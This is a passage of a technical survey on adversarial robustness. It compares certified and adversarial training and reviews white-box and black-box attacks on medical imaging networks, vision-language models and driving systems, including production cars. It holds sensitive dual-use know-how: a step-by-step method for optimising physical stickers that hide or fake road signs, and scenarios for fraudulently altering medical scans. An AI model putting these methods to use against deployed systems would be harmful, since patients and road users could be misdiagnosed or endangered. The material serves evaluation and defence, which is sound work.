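**SABR** computes interval bounds only for a small box around a point found by an attack. Suppose the small box has a radius of 0.05. The attack searches within 0.15 of the original input so that the small box stays inside the full one. It reaches (0.6, 0.35). In the box around that point, h1 is at least 0.85 and h2 is at most 0.35, so the margin is at least 0.85 − 0.35 − 0.5 = 0. This bound is much closer to the true minimum of 0.1 than the interval bound for the full box.

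Neither training loss proves that the network is robust, because the bound in SABR leaves out most of the box and the average in MTL-IBP is partly based on an attack. The developer still has to run a verifier on the finished network, but the verifier is far more likely to succeed. Certified training uses white-box attacks too, mainly because training on bounds for the whole box reduces accuracy too much.

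#### What the guarantee costs

Kaulen used MTL-IBP to train all six networks in his 2026 measurements. Ladner and colleagues report 83.54% clean accuracy and 66.04% certified accuracy for the narrower network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255.

At ε = 8/255, the most robust adversarially trained network has a clean accuracy 36 points higher than that of Kaulen's narrower network for that radius. The adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack is 70.65%, while the true robust accuracy of Kaulen's network is at most 36.83%. The adversarially trained network is probably more robust, because strong attacks usually find most counterexamples, but nobody has proved it. It is also much larger and had additional training data, so the training method alone does not explain the difference.

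A developer who needs a proof of robustness currently has to accept a much less accurate network, unless the perturbation radius is small. At ε = 2/255, the adversarially trained network that Melis and colleagues tested kept about 72% accuracy under AutoAttack, only six percentage points more than the certified accuracy of Kaulen's network.

#### Veriphi's opposite result

*Veriphi* reports that PGD training is far better than interval training for obtaining proofs on CIFAR-10. Deshmukh and colleagues trained three networks and give the following percentages of verified images:

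| ε | Ordinary training | Interval training | PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 82% | 78% | 94% |
| 0.004 | 13% | 10% | 80% |
| 0.008 | 0% | 0% | 58% |

The last radius is almost exactly 2/255, where Kaulen's network has a certified accuracy of 66.04%. Deshmukh and colleagues argue that interval bounds become useless on CIFAR-10, possibly because its images have 3,072 input values, compared with 784 for MNIST. But Kaulen's CIFAR-10 networks have the same number of inputs, and his TinyImageNet networks reach a certified accuracy of about 28% with 12,288 inputs.

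The conflict has several likely causes:

- **The training radii differ.** Deshmukh and colleagues used ε = 8/255 for PGD training but only 2/255 for interval training. A network that has trained on changes four times as large has an obvious advantage at small radii.
- **The interval training probably failed.** It did no better than ordinary training at any radius, although its whole purpose is to make bounds tighter.
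- **The methods and networks differ.** *Veriphi* uses plain interval training on small networks without convolutional layers. Kaulen used MTL-IBP on convolutional networks.
- **The percentages probably do not measure certified accuracy.** Certified accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, so 94% would require a clean accuracy of at least 94%. That is higher than the 93.26% of the best robust network in Al-Najjar and Jelasity's tests, while the *Veriphi* network has only about 191,000 parameters.

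The most plausible explanation for the 94% is that the program counted every prediction that stayed the same, including wrong ones. A network that gives nearly every image the same class would score very well on that measure. Deshmukh and colleagues do not report clean accuracy, which would settle the question.

Their results are therefore not good evidence for choosing PGD training when the aim is a proof. They suggest combining attacks with bounds and describe this as unexplored, but MTL-IBP already does it.

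### Attacks unlike those used in training

A network trained to resist one attack may still fail against another. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that training on PGD would protect a network against every attack that relies on gradients, because PGD kept finding equally high losses from different starting points. Their CIFAR-10 results supported this, as the network's accuracy under PGD was 45.8% with cross-entropy loss and 46.8% with Carlini and Wagner's loss.

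Later results support the conjecture only roughly. In Pan and Yao's tests on CIFAR-10, PGD training with averaged weights gave 54.17% accuracy under 50-step PGD but 50.49% under AutoAttack. LIET's accuracy was six points lower under AutoAttack, so it ranked ahead of PGD training under the PGD attack but slightly behind it under AutoAttack. A developer who trains and tests with similar attacks will therefore overestimate the network's robustness.

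Robustness can also disappear outside the training radius. Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network at ε = 0.3, and its accuracy dropped sharply when perturbations slightly exceeded that value.

Robustness to other kinds of change is harder to predict. The same MNIST network, trained only with a limit on the change to each pixel, also seemed to resist large changes when the limit applied to their total Euclidean size. That result may be too optimistic, because PGD may have missed counterexamples. Mądry and colleagues found that the network's first layer filtered out pixel values below certain thresholds, which blocks small changes to dark pixels but also gives PGD no gradient there.

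The min-max objective works for any set of allowed changes. A developer who is more worried about rotations or stickers than about small changes to every pixel can train on those instead, as long as an attack can search the new set quickly enough to run millions of times.

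## White-box attacks on medical networks

For a network that reads scans, a counterexample is an altered scan that still shows the same patient with the same disease but gets a different diagnosis. The harm depends on how the diagnosis changes, but accuracy under attack weights all errors equally. A patient whose melanoma is classified as benign may go without treatment, while one whose harmless mole is classified as malignant may have unnecessary surgery. Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues add in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification* that confusing two lung diseases does less harm if both need the same treatment.

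A doctor who reviews the network's diagnosis may catch a mistake caused by an attack, but not every system requires that review. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first image-reading algorithm that makes a diagnosis without a clinician's input.

### Who might alter a scan

The usual suspect is someone who wants money. Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, cite an estimate that medical fraud cost as much as $272 billion in 2011. They expected insurers to start asking for a network's confirmation before paying for a treatment, and described how people might cheat such a system:

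- A dermatologist who earns money from each operation alters photographs of borderline moles so that the network confirms the need for surgery.
- A drug company alters chest scans so that tumours appear to have responded to its drug.
- An insurer alters mildly abnormal eye images so that it has to pay for fewer operations.

These cases were hypothetical, though the first resembles that of a real Florida dermatologist who went to prison for performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. Submitting another patient's scan would be simpler than these attacks, but an insurer could detect the swap by comparing the scan with the patient's earlier ones, because retinal images, X-rays and skin photographs are often as individual as fingerprints. A small adversarial change leaves the identifying features in place.

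All three cheats already control the images, so they face only one of the two obstacles said to make real attackers rare. They would still need the network's weights or a good substitute network.

Outsiders may also reach the images. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues, 2020) cites an investigation that found more than 45 million medical images open to anyone on over 2,000 unprotected servers. An attacker who can read an archive still has to replace an image before the network processes it.

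Finlayson and colleagues suggest that the scanner store a hash of each image, a short code that changes if anyone edits a pixel, for the hospital or insurer to check later. This defence, which doesn't involve the network, would stop most digital tampering but not a sticker on the camera's lens.

Local robustness does not protect against a forger who changes what the image shows. *Jekyll* (2021) proposes attacks that make visible changes to medical images to mislead both the doctor and the network. If a forger adds a convincing tumour to a scan of a healthy lung, a network that reports a tumour has classified the image correctly.

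### White-box and black-box attacks on the same networks

Finlayson and colleagues tested three ResNet-50 classifiers, which they had pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs and then trained further on medical images. One detected diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, one detected collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, and one detected melanoma in magnified photographs of skin.

They ran 20 steps of PGD with ε = 0.02. For the black-box version, they transferred attacks from a separately trained network with the same architecture. They also designed visible patches that work on any image and compared them with patches made from real medical images. The table shows each classifier's accuracy.

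| Attack | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| PGD, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch from a real image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

White-box PGD found a counterexample for every test image. Hiding the weights from the attacker protected the skin classifier somewhat against PGD, but hardly at all against an adversarial patch. Patches taken from real images did far less damage than adversarial ones, so covering part of the picture explains only a little of the effect.

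The black-box attacker in this experiment still knew a lot about the target, because the substitute had the same architecture, ImageNet starting weights and training data. Bortsova and colleagues varied these conditions one at a time, using two architectures (Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121) and three tasks covering eye disease, chest X-rays and breast cancer that has spread to lymph nodes. Their attackers never had the target's trained weights and could not query the target.

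The performance measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that the network gives a random diseased image a higher score than a random healthy one. Random guessing gives 0.5. The table averages the results for FGSM and PGD at ε = 0.02. Since the pixel values ran from −1 to 1, this ε is 1% of the range, or about 2.5 brightness levels in an 8-bit image.

| Target and substitute | Eye | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
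|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained target, no attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Both pretrained, same architecture | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Both pretrained, different architectures | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Target with random starting weights, no attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Both random, same architecture | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Both random, different architectures | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

Finlayson and colleagues' black-box attack on retinal images reduced the network's AUC to almost 0.00, meaning that the network ranked practically every healthy eye as more diseased than every diseased one. This was probably due to the shared ImageNet weights, since the same attack without them left the AUC at 0.44. The lymph-node results show the opposite pattern, perhaps because pretraining did not improve accuracy on that task.

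Training the substitute on different patients also weakened the attacks considerably. Bortsova and colleagues therefore advise developers to avoid relying only on standard architectures and public data, and to keep design details private. This makes transfer attacks harder, but giving up pretraining lowered the eye network's AUC on unaltered images from 0.94 to 0.86, so every patient would get a less reliable result even if no one attacked the network.

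Developers increasingly build their classifiers of tissue images on pathology foundation models, which are large networks shared by many groups. *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025) presents a single faint noise pattern that, when added to any tissue image, degrades several of these models, including some that were not used to design it. Someone who tampered with a slide scanner's software could add such a pattern to every image without computing a new one each time.

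Vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, have the same weakness. *When Background Matters* (Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues, 2026) describes a black-box attack that makes several of these models give wrong but believable diagnoses on six kinds of medical image. Such errors are worse than strange ones because a doctor is less likely to question them.

### Adversarial training on skin images

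Neethunath, Raj and Pradeepan (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*, trained five architectures to tell benign from malignant skin lesions, with 2,637 images for training and 660 for testing. They trained each architecture once normally and once adversarially, using ten PGD steps at ε = 2/255 for the adversarial training.

They then attacked all ten networks at ε = 4/255, twice the training radius. The strongest attack was a shortened AutoAttack that included Square Attack and APGD with cross-entropy but not FAB or the DLR component.

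| Network | Ordinary: clean | Ordinary: AutoAttack | Adversarial: clean | Adversarial: FGSM | Adversarial: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 87.73% | 12.73% | 82.27% | 81.21% | 73.79% |
| DenseNet-121 | 89.55% | 0.30% | 70.15% | 85.61% | 46.97% |
| ResNet-50 | 88.94% | 0.00% | 60.15% | 82.73% | 27.88% |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 88.03% | 0.00% | 46.52% | 80.76% | 7.42% |
| MobileNetV2 | 85.15% | 0.00% | 70.15% | 66.36% | 0.15% |

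Neethunath and colleagues conclude that ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional design that borrows ideas from transformers, is much easier to defend than architectures built for phones. The ConvNeXt result looks sound, but the results for the other four networks are less convincing as a comparison of architectures, because three of those networks were more accurate under FGSM than on unaltered images.

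The adversarially trained ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B2 probably learned to infer the correct class from the attack itself, which would explain why the attack did not make them worse. With only two classes, the attack pushes benign images in one direction and malignant ones in the other, so the change reveals the class. Unaltered images lack this clue, and on them the two networks had AUCs of 0.45 and 0.39, which is worse than guessing. EfficientNet-B2's accuracy was 46.52%, while always answering "benign" would have scored about 55%.

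These results are stronger evidence that the training failed on four networks than that the networks cannot be defended. Each network was trained once, with the same settings for all. A different learning rate or a mix of altered and unaltered images might have changed the ranking.

Even for ConvNeXt, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about 5.5 points, which means 36 more wrong diagnoses among the 660 unaltered test images. But it raised accuracy under attack by 61 points. If every error did equal harm, adversarial training would reduce total harm only if attackers with the network's weights had altered more than about 8% of the images. Finlayson and colleagues called this tradeoff an ethical problem in 2018, since the more robust network misdiagnoses additional real patients to guard against attackers who may not exist.

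### Models that answer questions about scans

*SafeMed-R1* (Pramana, Ray and colleagues, 2025) applied adversarial training to vision-language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The dataset contained about 89,000 image-question pairs from eight kinds of imaging, including CT, MRI and ultrasound, with a fifth kept for testing. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models answered 95% of the test questions correctly, but PGD attacks on the images lowered this to about 25%.

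Their training has two stages, and both include PGD:

1. The model learns to reproduce expert reasoning and answers, while PGD alters the image to make the right text less likely.
2. The model writes several answers to each question, and a second model scores the reasoning. Reinforcement learning favours the answers with above-average scores, while PGD alters the image to lower the expected score.

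The resulting model kept 84.45% accuracy under PGD, the most encouraging figure for any medical network in these experiments. Like every accuracy under attack, it is an upper bound on robust accuracy. Pramana and colleagues found that models trained to write out their reasoning resisted attacks better than models that answered directly, and they suggest that interpretability and security support each other. That may be true, but the bound may also be loose, because the reasoning puts a long stretch of generated text between the image and the answer, which could make the gradient a poorer guide to changing that answer. An attack that averaged its gradient over many generated texts would help to distinguish real robustness from gradient masking.

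### Proofs for medical networks

The only medical network in the main track of VNN-COMP 2026 is a sentence classifier from the SafeNLP set. It identifies medical questions so that a chatbot can avoid giving harmful advice. The set's other network identifies when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine.

Ladner and colleagues describe how the proposers built the properties. A language model called Sentence-BERT turns each sentence into a list of numbers, 30 of which form the classifier's input. The proposers rewrote each sentence in ways that keep its meaning, from typing errors to full paraphrases, and took the smallest box containing the numbers for all the versions. The property holds if the classifier gives the right class everywhere in that box.

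Each network has a single hidden layer of 128 ReLUs and 4,226 parameters in total. A ResNet-50 like those in Finlayson and colleagues' tests has about 25 million, roughly 6,000 times as many.

Networks this small are easy to verify. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled each of the 1,080 properties within 20 seconds, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. The published results don't separate the medical network from the other one. PGD also found all 662 counterexamples, so whenever it failed on these two networks, the property was true. This suggests that attacks are reliable on tiny networks, but it is little evidence about the networks used in scanners.

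It is more worrying that 61% of the properties were false, even though the proposers had trained both networks on PGD examples from boxes of this kind. It is unclear how much these failures matter in practice, because a counterexample is a list of 30 numbers, and there may be no sentence that Sentence-BERT would turn into it. Proofs are also limited, since a patient may phrase the question in a way that falls outside the box.

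For large image models, SafeMed-R1 uses randomised smoothing instead of a verifier. It runs the model on many copies of the image, each with different random noise, and returns the most common answer. If that answer is common enough, a theorem guarantees, with a chosen statistical confidence, that no change to the image below a certain Euclidean size could alter it. The method works for networks of any size, but each diagnosis takes many runs of a model with billions of parameters. The guaranteed size also has to be large to cover every change allowed by the per-pixel limits in the other tests. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, changing every value by 2/255 gives a Euclidean size of about 3.

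### Does the worst case predict ordinary performance?

Most hospitals will worry less about fraud than about a new scanner, a different radiation dose or a different contrast setting. There is little evidence that a network's accuracy under attack measures how well it performs under these changes.

As a control, Bortsova and colleagues shuffled the adversarial changes so that each image received the same values in random places. At ε = 0.02, the shuffled noise lowered the AUC for eye images from 0.86 to 0.85, while the unshuffled changes lowered it to 0.44 with FGSM and 0.56 with PGD. On chest X-rays and lymph nodes, the shuffled noise had no measurable effect. A network can therefore be almost unaffected by random noise and still fail badly under an adversarial attack of the same size.

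A proof of local robustness doesn't settle the question either, because real noise often moves an image outside the box. If the sensor adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of one brightness level, about ten of an image's 150,528 values will typically move by more than four levels, which puts the noisy image outside the box for ε = 4/255. A technician who brightens the whole image by 5% of the range moves every value by almost 13 levels. The network may handle both images well, but the proof doesn't cover them.

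Adversarial training can even make ordinary performance worse, as it did in all five skin networks. A direct test of the link would take networks with different accuracies under attack and compare them on scans from a hospital that supplied no training data. None of the tables above contains that comparison.

A better approach is to make the allowed region resemble the variation a hospital expects. Al Nasim, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Securing the Diagnosis of Medical Imaging*, describe an attack by Tian and colleagues that does this for chest X-rays. It searches for a smooth, uneven change in brightness, called a bias field, which can also occur when an image is taken badly. The attack uses the network's gradients in the usual way, but its counterexamples look like images a radiology department could produce by mistake.

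Verifiers can work with such regions too. In the contest's Dist Shift set, a generative network takes a handwritten digit and a few extra numbers and produces a sheared version of the digit. The verifier checks the generator and the classifier as one network over a range of those extra numbers. Several tools settled all 72 properties. For a scanner, someone would first have to build a generator that accurately imitates changes in dose or contrast, since the proof would cover only images the generator can produce.

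### Does the altered input still make medical sense?

Pixel changes of 1% or 2% do not alter the patient's condition, so the original diagnosis should still apply. This reasoning does not hold for other kinds of medical data.

In *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems*, Liu (2025) attacked a system that chooses which health questions to ask and then predicts whether the person will die within four years. The data came from 182,630 records in a US health survey. To keep the altered answers believable, Liu imposed 247 medical rules, such as requiring a pregnant patient to be a woman between 15 and 50. Of the altered records, 97.6% met the rules. The white-box attacks' success rates ranged from 33% (FGSM) to 65% (AutoAttack).

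Some of the rules are too strict for real patients. One caps systolic blood pressure at 140 for anyone under 60, which excludes many people with high blood pressure. The bigger problem is that a believable altered record may describe a different person. If an attack changes the recorded blood pressure and the predicted risk changes with it, the new prediction may be correct for the altered record. Liu's results show that false answers can mislead the system, but they are weak evidence that it is too sensitive to small errors in otherwise accurate answers.

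Even with images, the right answer may be in dispute. Ghamizi and colleagues point out that radiologists often disagree about chest X-rays, and cite a study in which radiologists misread 32% of the abnormal ones. An X-ray can also show several diseases, so there is no single right class and the margin has no obvious definition. Ghamizi and colleagues propose counting how many of the network's k highest-ranked diseases are also among the top k in the reference diagnosis. With k = 2, if the reference lists a collapsed lung and fluid around the lung, and an attack makes the network report fluid and a mass, the network scores one out of two.

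Ghamizi and colleagues also reviewed 16 earlier studies of attacks on chest X-ray networks. Each study used a single data set, nine tested a single architecture, and only two included a strong defence. Their own tests covered three data sets, seven models and 18 diseases, and a network's apparent robustness changed significantly with the data set and with what the attacker knew. A robustness figure published for one hospital's X-rays may therefore not hold for another's.

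### What regulators ask for

In the European Union, Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples, which the article explicitly mentions. AI in medical devices generally counts as high-risk if the device needs an outside assessment before sale. The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these rules to such devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this until August 2028 at the latest, so the date depends on whether that amendment is in force.

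The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software lists evasion, the use of inputs crafted to cause a wrong output, among the threats manufacturers should consider. The agency's June 2025 cybersecurity guidance recommends threat modeling, penetration testing and fuzz testing, which feeds a program malformed or unexpected inputs. FDA guidance is not binding, but US law requires manufacturers of connected devices to submit cybersecurity information.

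Neither Article 15 nor the two FDA documents prescribe a white-box attack, a value of ε or a formal proof. A manufacturer could submit the results of PGD or AutoAttack as evidence of robustness, but could also argue that a signed image archive and a doctor's review make a successful attack unlikely. Fuzz tests cannot replace white-box attacks or formal proofs.

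## White-box attacks on driving networks

To fool a driving network, an attacker normally has to change something in the street, whereas someone tampering with a medical image can usually edit the file. The car's camera records the change from a different distance and angle in each frame, and other software processes the network's output before the car brakes or steers. White-box attacks can account for the changing views, but the rest of the car's software is harder to model, which is one reason attacks that fool a network often fail to change how the car drives.

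### Changing an object instead of an image

The usual box around an image lets every pixel change a little, whereas a sticker on a road sign can change only the pixels it covers, but to any printable colour. Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, point out that physical changes must still work when the light, angle and distance vary. Attackers therefore make them larger, which makes them easier for people to notice.

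Distance alone destroys most fine patterns. A sign 5 metres away looks ten times as wide as the same sign at 50 metres, so it covers about 100 times as many pixels. A detail that fills one pixel up close is lost further away because the camera averages it with its neighbours.

Shafiee and colleagues divide a self-driving system into five parts: sensing, localisation and mapping, motion planning, decision-making, and control. They warn that a mistake in sensing can pass through all the later parts and lead to a fatal decision. Later parts can also correct a mistake, for example when a map already shows the stop sign that the camera missed.

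Attacks can target systems other than sign recognition. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) lists attacks on vehicle detection, lane detection, lidar, the prediction of other road users' paths, and the software that estimates the car's position.

### Averaging the gradient over many views

Expectation over transformation, the method that averages gradients over the runs of a random network, also works for physical objects. Here the attacker averages over simulated views. Of the 50 attacks in Yan and Yin's table of classic methods, only two have a mark for physical use, and this is one of them. For a sticker on a stop sign, the attack works like this:

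1. Choose the area of the sign that the sticker will cover, and start with any pattern.
2. Simulate a batch of views by shrinking, rotating, blurring, brightening and darkening the image of the sign with its sticker.
3. Run the network forwards and backwards on each view to get the gradient with respect to the sticker's colours.
4. Average these gradients, and change the colours in the direction that lowers the average margin.
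5. Replace any colour that the printer can't produce with the nearest one it can, and repeat with new views.

To see why averaging helps, suppose a sticker has two adjustable values, a and b, each of which can change by up to 0.2. The margin is 0.1 − 2a + b when the camera is near and 0.1 + a − 2b when it is far away.

| Gradient used | a | b | Margin when near | Margin when far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
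| Near view only | +0.2 | −0.2 | −0.5 | 0.7 |
| Average of both views | +0.2 | +0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The attack on the near view easily fools the network at that distance but makes the sign more recognisable from farther away. The averaged attack is weaker up close but works at both distances.

With 50 views and 1,000 steps, the attack needs 100,000 passes through the network. That is far more than PGD needs for one image, but the attacker runs the attack only once and can then print the sticker any number of times.

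An attack that lowers the average margin across views can still fail in some of them. For example, margins of −0.5 near the sign and 0.3 far from it average −0.1, but an approaching car recognises the sign from afar, before the attack starts to work. An attacker who must succeed in every view should lower the highest margin instead.

### Signs, lidar and predicted paths

In the best-known physical attack, from 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues stuck black and white rectangles on a real stop sign, after optimising the stickers over photographs taken from different distances and angles. The network classified the sign as a 45 mph speed limit in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. However, the network was a classifier that only had to name signs already cropped from the image, whereas a car also has to find the sign in the scene.

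Irshad and colleagues tried to make adversarial changes to road signs look natural. They trained an image generator on clean and damaged signs, so that a short list of numbers, called a style code, controls the cracks, rust, dirt and fading in the generated picture. Their attack searches for a style code that lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct class. They report that the resulting images fool networks both digitally and in the physical world, and that training on them helps a network recognise signs with real damage.

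This allowed region is closer to what a car will meet on the road than a box of pixel changes is. But the search picks the most misleading damage the generator can draw, while real weather damage isn't selected to mislead the network. A successful attack therefore shows that a plausible-looking worn sign can fool the network, but not how many worn signs on real roads would.

To attack lidar, the attacker has to change shapes instead of colours. A lidar times the reflections of laser pulses to produce a cloud of points, so an object with an unusual shape can add misleading points. In 2020, James Tu and colleagues used gradients to design an object that, when placed on a car's roof in simulation, hid the car from a lidar detector 80% of the time.

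A path-prediction network takes the recent path of another car as input, so an attacker can mislead it by driving that car differently. In 2022, Qingzhao Zhang and colleagues found small, drivable changes to that path that raised the prediction error by more than 150%.

### Driving models that answer questions

Some researchers want vision-language models to interpret traffic scenes, partly because these models can explain their decisions in words. In *AUTOTRUST*, Hua, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested four driving models of this kind and two general ones on questions about images from a car's front camera.

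The white-box attack treated each question as a classification problem, with the possible answers as classes. It used ten steps of PGD with step size 2 and a radius of 16 brightness levels, twice the radius in most CIFAR-10 tests. The transfer attack used changes computed on a different model, Llama 3.2 with 11 billion parameters, in 100 smaller steps with the same radius. The table gives each model's accuracy as a simple average over the five sets of questions.

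| Model | Parameters | Unaltered images | Transfer attack | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (general) | Not public | 66.4% | 62.5% | – |
| LLaVA-v1.6 (general) | 7.6 billion | 63.9% | 61.4% | 0.8% |
| DriveLM-Agent | 3.9 billion | 53.6% | 53.6% | 14.6% |
| Dolphins | 9 billion | 52.7% | 50.8% | 2.6% |
| DriveLM-Challenge | 7.0 billion | 45.4% | 44.8% | 13.5% |
| EM-VLM4AD | 0.7 billion | 35.0% | 34.9% | 25.0% |

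The difference between the last two columns is the most useful result. Testing with only the transfer attack would have made LLaVA look nearly immune, but changes of the same size computed from its own gradients made it answer almost every question wrongly.

Hua and colleagues conclude that smaller models are more fragile. Their white-box results suggest the opposite, since EM-VLM4AD, by far the smallest model, came first or second on all five sets of questions. But it probably isn't robust in any useful sense. It answers only 35% of the questions correctly before any attack, and on three of the five sets the transfer attack left its accuracy unchanged, as if its answers hardly depended on the image.

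The attack on EM-VLM4AD may also have been weak. On two sets, the model's accuracy was up to 2.6 points higher under white-box attack than on unaltered images. An attack can never raise accuracy if it keeps the original image whenever it finds no more damaging alternative. Running the attack with more steps and several restarts would show whether the 25% figure would change.

These tests change every pixel of the camera image, which a person at the roadside cannot do. They also evaluate only answers to questions, so they don't show whether a wrong answer would change how a car drives.

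### Published attacks on production cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. Its black-box attack used altered speed-limit signs and fooled the car consistently in real driving conditions. Results from one car are weak evidence about other cars, and a later study tested several.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, borrowed or rented four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. They chose the three published attacks that had hidden real signs from networks other than the one each was designed on: RP2 (a version of Eykholt's method for detectors), SIB and FTE. None had public code, so they rebuilt all three. Their success rates were close to the published ones for RP2 and FTE, and higher for SIB.

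They computed each attack on two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and printed the resulting stickers. Then they drove each car towards the altered signs at 5 mph from about 50 metres away, in sunshine on the roof of a parking structure. Two of the cars can recognise stop signs and three can recognise speed limits, which gives 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and type of sign. They tried each one three times.

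Only two of the 30 combinations worked. Both hid the stop sign from the same car on all three attempts. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% against unfamiliar networks. FTE, which had the highest reported rate at 89.8%, did not work on any of the cars.

Three attempts are too few to judge any single combination, since an attack that succeeds 60% of the time would still fail three times in a row in about 6% of cases. The overall result of 84 failures in 90 attempts is much stronger evidence. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is generous, because they count every car sold by five brands after testing one model from each of four brands.

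#### Cars that remember signs

The failures may occur because many cars keep detected signs in memory. Wang and colleagues showed each parked car a sign for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past where the sign had been. Three of the four cars still reacted as if the sign were there. Ordinary object tracking typically drops a hidden object within three seconds.

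For a car with such a memory, hiding a sign means fooling the network at every moment when it could register the sign. Making the car see a sign that isn't there takes only one success. If there are m such moments and the attack succeeds at moment i with probability fᵢ, then:

chance of hiding a sign = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

chance of creating a false sign = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ)

If an attack has an independent 50% chance of succeeding at each of five moments, it hides a sign 3.1% of the time, because it must succeed at all five, and creates a false sign 96.9% of the time, because one success is enough.

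Wang and colleagues applied the first formula to white-box attacks on the public detectors the attacks were designed for. The table shows how often each attack hid a printed stop sign in single frames at six distances. The last row is their estimate for a car with a memory, averaged over common speeds and different times needed to register a sign.

| Distance to the sign | RP2 | SIB | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
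| 0–5 m | 41.8% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| 5–10 m | 10.0% | 56.6% | 57.1% |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% | 82.0% | 13.6% |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% | 99.2% | 3.1% |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% | 100% | 47.8% |
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% | 74.5% |
| Average over all distances | 56.8% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| Estimate for a car with a memory | 6.6% | 45.1% | 5.2% |

FTE has a respectable average success rate but almost always fails between 15 and 20 metres, where a car that remembers detected signs would register the sign. Such memory makes attacks that create false signs easier. Wang and colleagues estimate that the version of SIB that creates false stop signs would succeed 87.6% of the time with white-box access and 64.2% of the time on unfamiliar networks.

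The estimates treat the moments as independent, which may underestimate the attacker's chance of success. Neighbouring frames look alike, so an attack that works at one moment will probably work at the next. In the extreme case, where an attack either works or fails for a whole approach, one with a 50% chance of working at each moment would hide the sign throughout half of all approaches, however many moments there are.

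Memory can't fully explain why the attacks failed on real cars, because the only car without it resisted every attack and the only car the attacks fooled has it. The cars' networks may also differ too much from YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN for the attacks to transfer. Wang and colleagues could not separate the two causes because manufacturers don't let outsiders inspect the systems.

#### What this means for testing

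The study gives good reason not to use white-box success rates to predict how well attacks will work on the road. An attack that hides signs from a public detector 57% of the time may pose almost no risk to a particular car, while a white-box success rate for false signs may understate the risk. Wang and colleagues did not test false signs on the production cars, so their reassuring result applies only to hidden signs.

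This result does not show whether the networks in these cars are robust, because the attackers never had the weights. A manufacturer that has them could run a much stronger test. It could also include the car's memory in the attack by searching for a sticker that hides the sign at every distance, or for a poster that looks like a stop sign at at least one distance.

### What verifiers have proved

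VNN-COMP 2026 included several sets of problems related to driving. The table shows the results of α,β-CROWN, as Ladner and colleagues report them.

| Problem set | What can vary | Properties | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic-sign classifiers | Every pixel | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| Reduced YOLOv2 | Every pixel | 72 | 66 | 0 |
| CCTSDB YOLO (sign detection) | 2 inputs | 39 | 11 | 28 |
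| cGAN (distance to the car ahead) | 5 inputs | 21 | 8 | 12 |
| Adaptive cruise control | Not described | 50 | 34 | 16 |

No tool proved any robustness property of the traffic-sign classifiers, although the largest has only 1.8 million parameters. The proposers chose three images per network and five perturbation radii from 1 to 15, presumably in brightness levels out of 255. At least 80% of the properties turned out to be false, even though the best classifier labels 96.45% of German test signs correctly.

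These networks are also hard to attack with gradients because their units output only +1 or −1, which masks the gradient. Vibecheck found 22 counterexamples and a third verifier found one. SuperSimple, which relies on PGD, has no result for this set.

The YOLO results look much better, partly because the property is easier to satisfy. The network predicts five boxes in each of 169 parts of the image, 845 in all, and the property holds if at least one of them identifies the right object with enough confidence, so a proof doesn't rule out false detections elsewhere in the image. The proposers also trained the network adversarially, and Ladner and colleagues don't give the radius, so it is hard to judge how strong a guarantee the 66 proofs provide.

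In the cGAN set, an image generator produces the view from a car with another vehicle a chosen distance ahead. A second network estimates that distance from the image, and the verifier checks whether the estimate stays close to the chosen value. The images are at most 64 by 64 pixels. The generator has only five inputs, one for the distance and four for the surroundings, which keeps the problem manageable even though the largest network has 68 million parameters. Of the 20 properties that α,β-CROWN settled, 12 were false.

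α,β-CROWN settled all 50 properties in the cruise-control set, proving 34 and finding counterexamples to 16. Two other tools each found 17 counterexamples, so at least one property must have counted as both true and false. The contest's tolerance for rounding in the output would allow this.

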